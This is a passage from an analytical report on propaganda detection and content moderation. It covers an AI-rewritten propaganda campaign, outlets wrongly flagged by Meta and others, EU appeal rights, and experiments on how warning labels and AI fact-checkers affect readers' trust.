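| Stray English | 42 | An English invitation to subscribe, in a French article |

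The first kind can be extremely strong evidence. One article still contained a checklist of editorial instructions, which comes close to a written statement of purpose. Stray English is much weaker evidence, because a small French newspaper whose website runs on an English template could easily display the same invitation to subscribe. Icard and colleagues did not check the language model's findings against human labels, so the counts are approximate.

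Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the mainstream ones. Used alone, this overlap would be a weak test for propaganda because it would miss about nine in ten propaganda articles. If 1% of all articles were propaganda, only about 4% of the articles it flagged would be propaganda.

Finally, they tried to identify the model that had written the articles. They asked seven models to rewrite both sets of articles, on the theory that a model changes AI-written text less than human writing. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future had already named three versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely sources, and all three changed the propaganda less than the other set. So did two models that nobody had suspected, Mistral and the related Zephyr, and Mistral showed the largest difference. The test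 therefore supports the attribution to Llama but doesn't rule out other models.

These results are convincing evidence that the operation used AI to rewrite news for political ends. But French officials and Recorded Future had exposed the websites before the researchers collected the articles. The study therefore shows how to investigate a known campaign, but does not test whether the same methods could find an unknown one among thousands of honest local news sites. More careful operators could delete the leaked instructions, and the researchers note that the absence of such traces does not prove that a person wrote an article.

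Looking for networks of hidden accounts also misses propaganda that people publish openly, such as a misleading column by a named writer in a newspaper with a known owner. It misses genuine readers who share a covert campaign's article after Meta has removed the accounts that first posted it. Meta's reports describe the networks it took down, so readers cannot tell from them how many networks it failed to find, or how often it mistook a group of real activists for a covert network.

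## Case reports: legitimate writing wrongly flagged

Meta estimates that about one in eleven of Facebook's removals is a mistake. Individual incidents show how a mistake happens and what it does to the people involved, which an average can't. The best-documented false accusations came mostly from security filters, human fact-checkers and lists of outlets, rather than from software that looks for persuasion techniques.

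### A security filter blocks a newsroom

Kansas Reflector is a nonprofit website that covers state politics. On the morning of 4 April 2024, its editors tried to share on Facebook a column in which the filmmaker Dave Kendall criticised the company for rejecting certain kinds of advertising. Facebook refused the link twice, so they posted a link to their home page instead. Within half an hour, Facebook had removed every post linking to the site, including readers' posts, as Wirestone and Smith (2024) reported that day in *Facebook has blocked Kansas Reflector*.

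The site had published more than 6,000 articles since 2020. Facebook falsely warned people who had shared them that the site was a cybersecurity risk. Some users apparently received a different accusation. Marion County Record's *News site blocked; others threatened* (2024) reports that Facebook told users the articles contained "dangerous misinformation".

Most of the links came back after about seven hours. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, apologised and said the error had nothing to do with the criticism of Meta, but Facebook still rejected the column. The next day the editors tried to post the column from two other sites that had republished it. Facebook rejected those copies too, then removed all links to both sites for about three hours. Smith, the Reflector's editor in chief, reports that Stone blamed "a mistaken security issue" and would not elaborate.

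Many readers suspected censorship, with some support from the fact that all three blocked sites had carried the column. Stone insisted that the problem lay with the sites' domains, not with anything they had published. In a post quoted in CNN's *Meta is accused of censoring a non-profit newspaper and an independent journalist*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, guessed that it was a bug or that a safety measure had caught the domain by mistake. Stone's denial could be true even though all three sites had carried the column, because software might have mistaken something on the column's page for malicious code and blocked every domain that carried the page, whatever opinions the column expressed. Meta did not give the Reflector the technical details that could have settled the question.

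Spam filters can also block legitimate news. In July 2024 Facebook wrongly labelled scores of posts by In-Depth Solomons, a newsroom in Solomon Islands, as spam and blocked them. Meta blamed a "technical error". But OCCRP (2024), the investigative reporting network to which the newsroom belongs, quotes an expert who thought users had probably reported the posts as spam. If so, people who disliked the coverage could have had it blocked by complaining.

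### Meta's errors before the 2026 elections

In autumn 2026 Meta restricted three political campaigns in the weeks before elections in Brazil and the United States. The campaigns were advocacy, not news reporting.

| Account | What Meta did | Reason Meta gave | When it came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, president of Brazil | Disabled his Facebook page and restricted his campaign's ad account on 23 September | None at first, later technical errors | Page back within two days |
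| No Kings, an American protest coalition | Took its Instagram account offline on 17 October, during a day of national protests | Very frequent posting; a day later, bot-like reading | Visible after 90 minutes, able to post after about three and a half hours |
| Angie Nixon, Senate candidate in Florida | Suspended her Instagram page for Latino voters on 27 October, during a rally | Breach of the rules on "account integrity", later a system error | By the next morning |

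Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, compares Meta's two explanations of the No Kings suspension. Stone first said that accounts which post, share or comment very often can trigger automated systems. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Stone then said that reading was the main trigger. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, quotes him as saying that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had read profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume, which Meta's security software flagged as bot-like.

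If the second explanation is correct, the wording of the group's posts played no part, so even software that understood political rhetoric perfectly would have made no difference. But Meta's first explanation didn't fit the facts, which made the second harder to believe.

Wallace reports that on 15 October Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat Lula and his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, equally or face a fine of about $98,000 a day. Four days later, the court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta listed 17 measures it was taking, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts.

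One of the campaign's complaints was about Meta's translation software, which had turned a Portuguese comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a future president. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* also reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally. Prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate and that this undermined Meta's explanation of technical faults. But a technical fault can affect one candidate more than another without anyone intending it, though the candidate loses the same audience either way.

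Meta's Oversight Board also criticised the company over No Kings and the Brazilian election, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

### A fact-checker's label on a medical journal

People can make the same sort of mistake without software. In November 2021 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published an investigation into Ventavia, a contractor that ran three of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. A former employee, Brook Jackson, alleged that the company had falsified data and been slow to follow up on side effects.

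About a week later, readers began reporting trouble sharing the article on Facebook. Some saw a "missing context" label that linked to a critique by Lead Stories, one of Facebook's outside fact-checkers. Lead Stories argued mainly that the allegations did not invalidate the results of the whole trial. The *BMJ*'s editors wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the fact-check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" and pointing out that it had identified no false statement in their article. Facebook referred the journal back to Lead Stories, which stood by its decision.

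Lead Stories had reason to worry, because Ventavia had enrolled only about 1,000 of the trial's 44,000 participants and opponents of vaccination were sharing the investigation as proof that the vaccine was unsafe. But Facebook labeled the journal's article, even though other people had made most of the misleading claims. As with the *Chicago Tribune*'s vaccine story, a note adding the missing numbers would have been a milder response.

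### Lists of outlets

In November 2016 the *Washington Post* reported on PropOrNot, an anonymous group that had listed more than 200 websites as routine carriers of Russian propaganda. Alongside Russian state media, the list included American sites such as the finance blog Naked Capitalism and the left-wing magazine Truthdig. PropOrNot judged sites by what they published, regardless of motive, so a site whose writers opposed American foreign policy for independent reasons could end up on the list.

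A lawyer for Naked Capitalism demanded a retraction. The *Post* left the article up but added an editor's note two weeks after publication, saying that it did not vouch for PropOrNot's findings and that the group had since removed some sites from its list. By then many other outlets had repeated the story.

Ratings can also cost a publication money even if its readers never see the ratings. In April 2024 Freddie Sayers, the editor of the British opinion site UnHerd, reported that the Global Disinformation Index had put the site on a list that advertising companies used to avoid disinformation. He said UnHerd was earning only 2% to 6% of the advertising income its agency expected for an audience of its size. When the agency asked for a review, the Index kept its rating and cited "anti-LGBTQI+ narratives", naming several of the site's writers.

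The Index defined disinformation broadly enough to cover harmful narratives even when the individual facts were true. Most readers, though, will take the word as an accusation of deceit. A company may have good reasons not to advertise beside these strongly disputed views, but it can make that choice without calling the articles disinformation.

### AI that judges journalism

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* began using AI to label the political position of opinion articles and add opposing views. Beneath a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan in Anaheim, California, the software added a note that some local accounts had presented the Klan of the 1920s as a response to social change rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement. Critics took this as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed the note. Arellano thought the note was accurate, since local people had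 long played down the Klan's racism. It described a bad argument that people had really made, but because it appeared under the heading of opposing views, readers could easily think the newspaper was endorsing that argument.

A more ambitious attempt followed in April 2026, when the lawyer Aron D'Souza launched a company called Objection. SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* describes how it worked:

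1. A client paid at least $2,000 to challenge a claim in the media.
2. The company notified the author, who could offer a correction or evidence.
3. Investigators and software gathered further evidence.
4. An "AI tribunal" reached a verdict, which the company published permanently, even if the author had refused to take part.

According to The Daily Beast's *Why Trump’s Weird Billionaire Pal Is a Threat to Press Freedoms*, the jury consisted of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google.

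Objection told Gary Baum of *The Hollywood Reporter* that the film financier Michael Sackler had paid it to assess a sceptical article Baum had written about him five years earlier. Baum's account, excerpted in beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*, shows that a reporter can face such a challenge long after publication, but it is not evidence of a wrong verdict.

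D'Souza defends the service by arguing that almost nobody can afford to challenge a false story in court. He also told Baum that many journalists are more powerful than billionaires, in a passage that Roush (2026) quotes in *The website putting journalists on trial*. The first argument is much better, though many of the people newspapers write about can't afford $2,000 either.

Objection's models received evidence from outside the article, so they had a better basis for judging than a detector that reads only the wording. But reporters who rely on confidential sources could not hand over their best evidence without exposing someone, so a true story might have looked unsupported. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told SAN that such a system would further burden whistleblowers. D'Souza did not deny that it could deter them and said it was better for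 sources to go on the record.

Parmar (2026) reports in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* that Objection took its site down in late May. D'Souza said that clients had been asking for more complex investigations and that the company was rebuilding the service.

### What a wrong flag costs

How many readers a publisher loses depends on the timing of the block and how much the publisher relies on the platform. Facebook supplied only 2% to 3% of the Reflector's web traffic, so a longer block would hardly have changed its work. No Kings lost its largest channel at the height of its protests, and a week before the vote, Nixon lost a page meant to reach Latino voters.

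Damage to a reputation can outlast the block. Clay Wirestone, Kansas Reflector's opinion editor, writes in *‘Facebook has nuked our page’* that he was still reassuring readers three days later that nobody had hacked the site. Facebook had sent the false warning to people who had shared the Reflector's articles, but Stone refused to send them a correction. "You guys will cover it," he told the Reflector's editor. Wirestone and the editor also spent days dealing with Meta near the end of the state's legislative session, when they would normally have been covering decisions on taxes and spending.

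The incident also led another newspaper, the *Kansas City Star*, to censor itself. It wrote an editorial about the block and then announced that it would not share the piece on its Facebook page, "Just to be safe." Such decisions usually go unrecorded, so it is hard to know how common they are.

An accusation about intent or identity is particularly hard to disprove. On 30 October 2026 Meta suspended the Facebook page of Crust News, an outlet that had published a leak from the US Department of Homeland Security the day before. Meta said the page "may misuse our platform to pretend to be a local or domestic voice". According to Crust News (2026), the notice gave no example of anything the outlet had posted or done. Nobody has established whether the suspension was a mistake or had any connection with the leak.

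An editor accused of printing the wrong number of pupils in the school-lunch story can produce the council's minutes. A charge of pretending to be local is harder to disprove, because a well-organised front operation would also have an address, a company registration and the names of staff to show. If Meta doesn't disclose what made it suspicious, the editor can only guess which evidence would help. Meta may have a good reason to withhold the details, since a real covert network could use them to avoid detection next time.

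### Harmful material that stayed up

Platforms also let through much content that they should block. Cunha (2026), in *Meta Blocks President Lula's Facebook Page and Campaign Ads*, describes two tests from the weeks before Meta disabled the page. Amnesty International submitted 15 AI-generated political ads containing disinformation about Brazil's elections, and Meta failed to block most of them. In a similar test by the campaign group Eko, Meta approved 87% of the ads, including some that depicted execution-style threats against lawmakers.

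Campaigners designed these ads to test Meta's defences, so the results can't show what share of real ads are harmful. But Meta missed obvious violations in the same country and month in which it wrongly disabled the president's page. Stricter filters might have stopped more of the ads, but they would probably also have caused more mistakes like the one that affected Lula.

Platforms also fail to stop real campaigns. In the last week of October 2026, false accusations of sexual assault against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, spread widely on X. Unger (2026), in *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies*, cites NewsGuard's finding that they came from Russian deepfakes. Unger, who writes a partisan newsletter, blames X's owner, Elon Musk, but the spread of the videos alone does not show that anyone at X wanted it. A correction that arrives after the election does little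 to help the candidate, which is a strong argument for letting platforms act fast.

### Rights of notice and appeal in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users three main protections when a platform restricts what they post:

- Article 17 requires a statement of reasons. The platform must identify the rule it applied and the facts it relied on, and disclose whether it used automation. This covers demotion as well as removal.
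- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.
- Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually for nothing or a small fee. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the platform.

These rights would not have covered campaigns in Florida or Brasília, but Nixon's case shows that an appeal may be of little use during an election. Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, reports that Instagram gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal. That deadline was 180 days away, and the vote was in seven days. A European candidate who went to an outside body in the last week of a campaign could win the case months after losing the election.

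The Act also does not cover some organisations that make accusations. The Global Disinformation Index and PropOrNot did not host the articles they judged, so Article 17 would not have required them to give the writers reasons. A publisher they flag may be able to sue for defamation, which is slow and expensive.

The European Media Freedom Act tries to deal with the timing. Under Article 18, which took effect in August 2025, the largest platforms must let news organisations declare themselves as media. They have to declare, among other things, that they are editorially independent of governments and parties, that they answer to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and that they do not publish AI-generated material without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give reasons before restricting the organisation's content for breaking its terms, and allow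 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The duty does not apply to illegal content, or to measures against systemic risks under the Digital Services Act.

A rule like Article 18 in Kansas might have given the Reflector a day to explain that its site was safe. But Meta maintained that the block had nothing to do with content, and a platform could use that argument to claim that Article 18 didn't apply. The article would not have helped No Kings or Nixon, because neither is a news organisation.

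The main dispute is over who should count as media. Critics of a media privilege fear that propaganda sites will declare themselves news outlets and gain a day's delay, which may be long enough for a false story to spread. The Storm-1516 sites, some of which copied the identity of real newspapers, show that this fear is realistic. Publishers reply that editors already answer to courts and regulators, and that a technology company should not overrule them without a hearing. The declaration offers some protection against impostors, because a platform can check whether the named regulator knows of the site.

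Small publishers, by contrast, may struggle to get this protection. The Handbasket, one of the two sites that Facebook blocked for republishing Kendall's column, is the work of a single journalist, Marisa Kabas. A European equivalent might not belong to any press council, and the platform initially decides whether to accept its declaration. If there is reasonable doubt about whether an outlet is properly regulated, the platform must consult the national regulator. This check is sensible where the regulator is independent, but a government that controls its regulator could use it to protect friendly outlets and deny critics the same protection.

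### Whether one side suffers more

Legum lists the No Kings suspension among a series of errors affecting critics of Donald Trump. Those affected include Lula and a group of Albanian activists who were protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Legum also describes Meta's ties to the administration, including the $1 million it gave for Trump's inauguration and the $25 million it paid to settle his lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook. Legum asked Meta whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, but the company did not answer the question.

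These are good reasons to investigate, but a list of cases chosen by the victims' politics can't show that one side suffers more. If a platform wrongly suspends one political account in 1,000 each month, regardless of its views, and has 20,000 such accounts on the left and 20,000 on the right, it will wrongly suspend about 20 on each side every month. A reporter who followed only one side could publish 20 genuine cases and never see the other 20. In Brazil, Bolsonaro's campaign eventually joined the court case and complained of unfair treatment too.

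To detect bias, investigators would need to know how many accounts each side has, how many of those the platform wrongly restricted, and whether both sides' accounts behaved similarly in ways that trigger its filters. Platforms hold most of that information.

Well-known cases also cannot show how often mistakes happen, because they are the ones that attract attention. The Reflector had a parent organisation with technical staff, and within days CNN had covered its case and the novelist Margaret Atwood had publicly supported it. A blogger with 200 readers who lost a page on the same morning would probably have had only the appeal form. Quick corrections may therefore be much more common among mistakes that reach the newspapers than among the rest.

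## Experiments and surveys: what warnings do to readers' trust

The harm a wrong label does to a writer and the good a correct label can do both depend largely on whether readers believe the label. Case reports can't measure these effects, because nobody knows what the same readers would have thought without the label. Experimenters can estimate them by showing headlines with labels to one randomly chosen group and without labels to another.

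Most of these experiments tested labels that mark a claim as false or disputed. A highlight that marks loaded language gives readers different information, so results for one may not apply to the other.

### When the warning is right

The largest body of evidence on correct labels comes from Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. They combined 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, who looked at true and false news posts. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts. In ten experiments they rated the posts' accuracy, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises the results:

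| Effect of a warning on a false post | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the post | 27.6% lower | 12.9% lower |
| Willingness to share it | 24.6% lower | 16.7% lower |

These are relative reductions. If 30% of people believed a false post without a label, a 27.6% reduction would leave about 22% believing it.

In a separate survey of 1,000 people, Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among those who knew more about the news. The labels still worked on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though less well. Because of such distrust, some researchers had expected labels to fail with these readers or even to strengthen their belief in the false post.

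Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might heed warning labels from a source they say they distrust. Some may have claimed distrust in the survey to express loyalty to their party. Others may worry about looking foolish if they share something labelled false, or the label may prompt them to reread the headline. The reason matters to a writer whose article is labelled by mistake, because a reader who looks again might notice the mistake, while one who fears embarrassment will avoid the article anyway.

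The experiments couldn't test the effect of mistaken warnings because the warnings appeared only on false posts. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* has the same limitation. Its researchers attached notes or flags to all of the misleading posts and none of the accurate ones, and they call for tests of mistaken labels.

### When the warning is wrong

An experiment in April 2017 tested the effect of mistaken warnings. Researchers showed 434 Americans a four-minute video of three speeches in the House of Representatives, followed by a news article about the speeches. Some people got an accurate article, some got one with several facts changed, and some got one too vague to help. The researchers then warned a random selection of readers that some information in the article was inaccurate. Everyone then took a 20-question test on what the speakers had said.

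The warning was false for people who had read the accurate article. It lowered their score on nine of the questions from about 76% to 68%. Their score on the other 11 fell by about five points, which could have been chance. They chose "none of the answers are correct" for about 15% of questions, compared with 7% among people who read the same article without a warning. They also rated the article less credible.

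Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. The effect was limited in this experiment. People who had read the vague article scored 59%, so on the nine questions the false warning removed about half of what readers had learned from the accurate article. The correct warning didn't help much. Readers of the misleading article scored 46% on the altered facts without a warning and 52% with one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

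One likely reason is that the warning didn't specify which facts were wrong. If a label on the school-lunch story gives the true number of pupils as 1,200, readers can correct that figure and keep the rest, but if the label only reads "contains inaccuracies", they have to guess which parts are wrong.

Google has put even broader warnings in banners above whole pages of unreliable search results. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* found that such banners may backfire. A label calling an outlet a source of propaganda is similarly broad.

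### What a missing label implies

Labels can also change what readers think of unlabeled items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, point out that a headline may lack a warning because nobody has checked it, or because somebody has checked it and found it to be true. A reader who considers the second possibility should trust the headline a little more.

They show this with a model of how a rational reader would update a belief. In a simplified version, fact-checkers never label a true headline by mistake. Let p be the reader's initial confidence that a headline is true, and c the chance that a false headline gets a label:

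confidence when there is no label = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

A reader who starts out 50% confident that a headline is true, and who thinks half of all false headlines get labels, should be 67% confident that an unlabelled headline is true. If only 5% of false headlines get labels, the figure is 51%. Readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers can cover will therefore trust unlabelled false headlines too much.

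In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag on half of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Perceived accuracy rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are small, perhaps because many people didn't notice the tag. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought someone had checked and verified the headline.

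The second experiment used a much more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline.

| Headline | Would share, no labels in use | Would share, "FALSE" labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% |

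In the first row, the "no labels" group saw the headlines without a stamp. The warnings reduced sharing even of false stories that favoured the reader's own party, from 33.7% to 16.7%.

Because three-quarters of the false headlines had a label, average sharing of false headlines still fell, from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effects stayed the same size, labelling fewer than about 32% of false headlines would have increased average sharing. The threshold would probably be lower on a real platform, because the researchers had told participants that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines, so a missing label meant more than it would on Facebook.

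Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. This removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicts, because a missing label now meant only that nobody had checked the headline. People in this group were slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than people who saw no labels.

Technique detectors could have the same side effect. The calm article that leaves the charity out of the school-lunch story would get no highlights, and some readers might take that as a sign it was fair. This is only a guess, because Pennycook and colleagues tested fabricated stories. The remedy would be hard to copy, because software that reads only the wording can't certify an article as fair.

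### When people believe less of everything

A warning might also make people warier of news in general. In autumn 2022, researchers tested this with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Most participants saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented false ones on a four-point scale.

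| Posts shown in the United States | Change in belief in false statements | Change in belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check concentrating on the claim | −0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
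| The same coverage, with context on how rare misinformation is | −0.27 | −0.13 |

In Poland, four of the six kinds of post, including the fact-check that focused on the claim, lowered belief in true statements. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant. The posts hardly changed people's stated trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions in any of the three places. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects in that group had disappeared.

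The tips for spotting biased news come closest to technique detection, because they concern how a story is told. They had the worst result in the American table, slightly reducing belief in true statements without clearly improving judgments of false ones. The reduction was only borderline significant, and reading general tips is different from seeing a particular sentence highlighted. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that teaching people about slant will make them better judges of fact.

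### AI as the fact-checker

When an AI system decides what is false, readers' reactions depend on how often it is right and how well they can tell when it is wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran an early test with ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked whether they believed or would share each one.

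ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on true headlines, confirming only three, calling four false and being unsure about 13. The people who saw its answers reacted as follows:

- Belief in the true headlines that it called false fell by 12.8 percentage points.
- Belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points.
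- Willingness to share the true headlines that it confirmed rose by 11.1 points.

The researchers mainly measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's answers did not improve it, while fact-checks written by people raised it by 18 points. Most of that gain came from greater belief in true headlines, which rose by nearly 16 points, a benefit that a service would miss if it only labeled headlines as false.

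The rise in belief when ChatGPT gave uncertain answers may have come from their wording. The answers often began by describing the event as possible and then stated that ChatGPT had no information, which some readers could have taken as mild support.

Newer models can search the web, and they judge far more headlines correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 in two experiments with 705 Americans. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One version of the chatbot had left-leaning sources and instructions, and the other had right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

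| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline hurt readers' judgment about as much as a correct verdict helped it. Readers evidently couldn't tell the chatbot's mistakes from its correct answers, though they were somewhat more resistant when it called a false headline true. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot, so part of the change could have come from thinking about them again. But that wouldn't explain why trust rose or fell depending on the verdict.

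The two versions correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of true headlines and between 85% and 91% of false ones. Labelling was easier in this test than it would be on a platform, because the researchers took all the false headlines and 38% of the true ones from fact-checking organisations, and told the chatbot to cite such organisations where possible. A new story about a town council's school lunches, for example, would have no fact-check to cite.

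The chatbot's politics had little influence on whether people followed it. In the first experiment, a chatbot that readers saw as politically distant was less able to raise their trust in true headlines that favoured the other side, but its effect on false headlines was unchanged. A direct warning about bias seems to matter more. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people that it was biased against their party. The two results are compatible, because people may ignore a chatbot's slant until someone points it out, and they may defer less on economic policy than on whether an event took place.

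Readers' reactions may also depend on whether a label comes from AI or from people. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a 2020 study in which labels from fact-checkers discouraged sharing more than labels from AI, the news media or the public did. He et al. cite a later experiment in which AI labels worked best on people with little trust in news organisations.

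Help from AI does not necessarily make people better at judging news on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with GPT-4o raised their accuracy by 21 points on average. But when they judged new items on their own straight after using the AI, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

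That decline is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. Every participant used the AI, so there was no comparison group to show whether people were getting tired or bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could have been chance. The later decline came almost entirely from people accepting more fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. If the AI had made people suspicious of everything, they should have started rejecting real news.

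### Highlighting the technique

Highlighting a propaganda technique doesn't tell readers whether a claim is true, so experimenters have to measure other outcomes. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured critical thinking with a questionnaire about how participants had approached an article. They also asked participants whether the article contained propaganda and tested whether they could identify propagandistic statements.

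Their tool was a browser extension that used GPT-4o to highlight 14 techniques. They divided 506 people into five groups of about 100:

| Group | Help received |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Low dose | An overview of the 14 techniques |
| Medium dose, first version | Highlights with explanations |
| Medium dose, second version | Highlights with factual context |
| High dose | Highlights with explanations and context |

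While using the tool, people scored higher for critical thinking than the control group. Based on the published test statistics, the differences were about 0.3 standard deviations for the two medium groups and 0.5 for the high-dose group, which are small to moderate effects. This agrees with a 2024 user study by Liudmila Zavolokina and colleagues, which found that a similar tool increased critical thinking and awareness of propaganda. The two teams overlapped, so the studies are not fully independent.

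The benefit disappeared when readers no longer had the tool. All five groups read another article without it, and their scores did not differ significantly. A week later, 424 of the participants returned to read a third article, and the tool had left no consistent benefit at any dose.

Even the immediate gain is uncertain. The groups with the tool were reading a different article from the control group at that point, and they had more to do. The extra work alone could have made them think harder. The gain in thinking was also self-reported. People who had used the tool said they were more aware of propaganda, but they were no better at identifying propagandistic statements.

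Readers who gain confidence without gaining skill could wrongly distrust honest writers. The study's list of techniques illustrates the appeal to authority with a sentence reporting that the World Health Organisation had called a new medicine the most effective treatment for a disease. A reader who learns to distrust such sentences will distrust a lot of ordinary health reporting, much as critics in the 1930s feared that learning to spot propaganda devices would make people cynical. Hoferer and colleagues did not test this, because they varied how much help people got but not whether the article was honest.

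A better experiment would put the same kind of highlights on a fair opinion column and a deceptive one, then ask readers how much they trusted each writer and which factual claims they believed. It should also include some wrong highlights, because models often flag innocent sentences. If trust fell equally for both writers, the highlights would be making readers suspicious without helping them decide which writer to trust.

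### What people say and what they do

What people say about their trust in fact-checkers poorly predicts how they respond to a warning. Many of Martel and Rand's participants said they distrusted fact-checkers but still followed the fact-checkers' labels. Willingness to share is also self-reported, although Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that headlines people say they would share are shared more on Twitter.

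Platforms can observe whether users actually share a post after seeing a warning. According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), Meta reports that at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post on Facebook or Instagram change their minds when they see a fact-checker's warning. In Spain the figure is 59%. These figures don't show how many people would have stopped at any pop-up, or how many of the warnings were right. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in showing that warnings work.

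People also choose to ask AI about what they read. *Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges on X between users and Grok, the platform's AI assistant. It describes this use as widespread but shallow, and as running alongside Community Notes without coordination.

People's political leanings affect which AI they choose. In the second experiment by He and colleagues, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the chatbot with left-leaning sources, while 64% of conservatives picked the one with right-leaning sources. He and colleagues also cite preliminary work showing that demand for AI fact-checks on X is growing in both parties, and that Republicans tend to prefer Grok to its more neutral rival Perplexity.

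None of this shows that people would accept AI deciding what a platform removes or demotes. Someone who asks Grok about a headline can ignore the answer or ask another model, but columnists and their readers have no such choice when a platform demotes an article based on an AI's assessment. If a survey measures only whether people "trust AI to check facts", its results won't distinguish between these two situations.

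### Better judgement or general suspicion?

Supporters of labels can point to large experiments in which people believed and shared fewer falsehoods. Critics can point to true statements that lost credibility along with the false ones. Discernment separates the two possibilities, as this invented example shows:

| Reader | True stories believed | False stories believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
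| Before any warning | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After a warning that helps | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| After a warning that spreads suspicion | 55% | 15% | 40 points |

An experimenter who asked only about false stories would report the same success in both cases.

By this measure, specific and correct fact-checks do well. In the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the gap between sharing of true and false headlines grew from 11 points to about 23, even counting the false headlines that had no label. Both kinds of fact-check also improved discernment among the Americans in the 2022 experiment, even though they lowered belief in true statements. The general tips and the news coverage of misinformation didn't improve discernment, and in Poland the coverage without context made it worse.

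Discernment has a weakness too, because it weights true and false stories equally, while most people see far more true ones. The American fact-check lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 and in true ones by 0.11. If less than about 23% of what somebody reads is false, their belief in true statements falls more in total than their belief in false ones. Whether the fact-check is still worthwhile depends on how harmful the falsehoods are, and in the United States both effects disappeared within a week.

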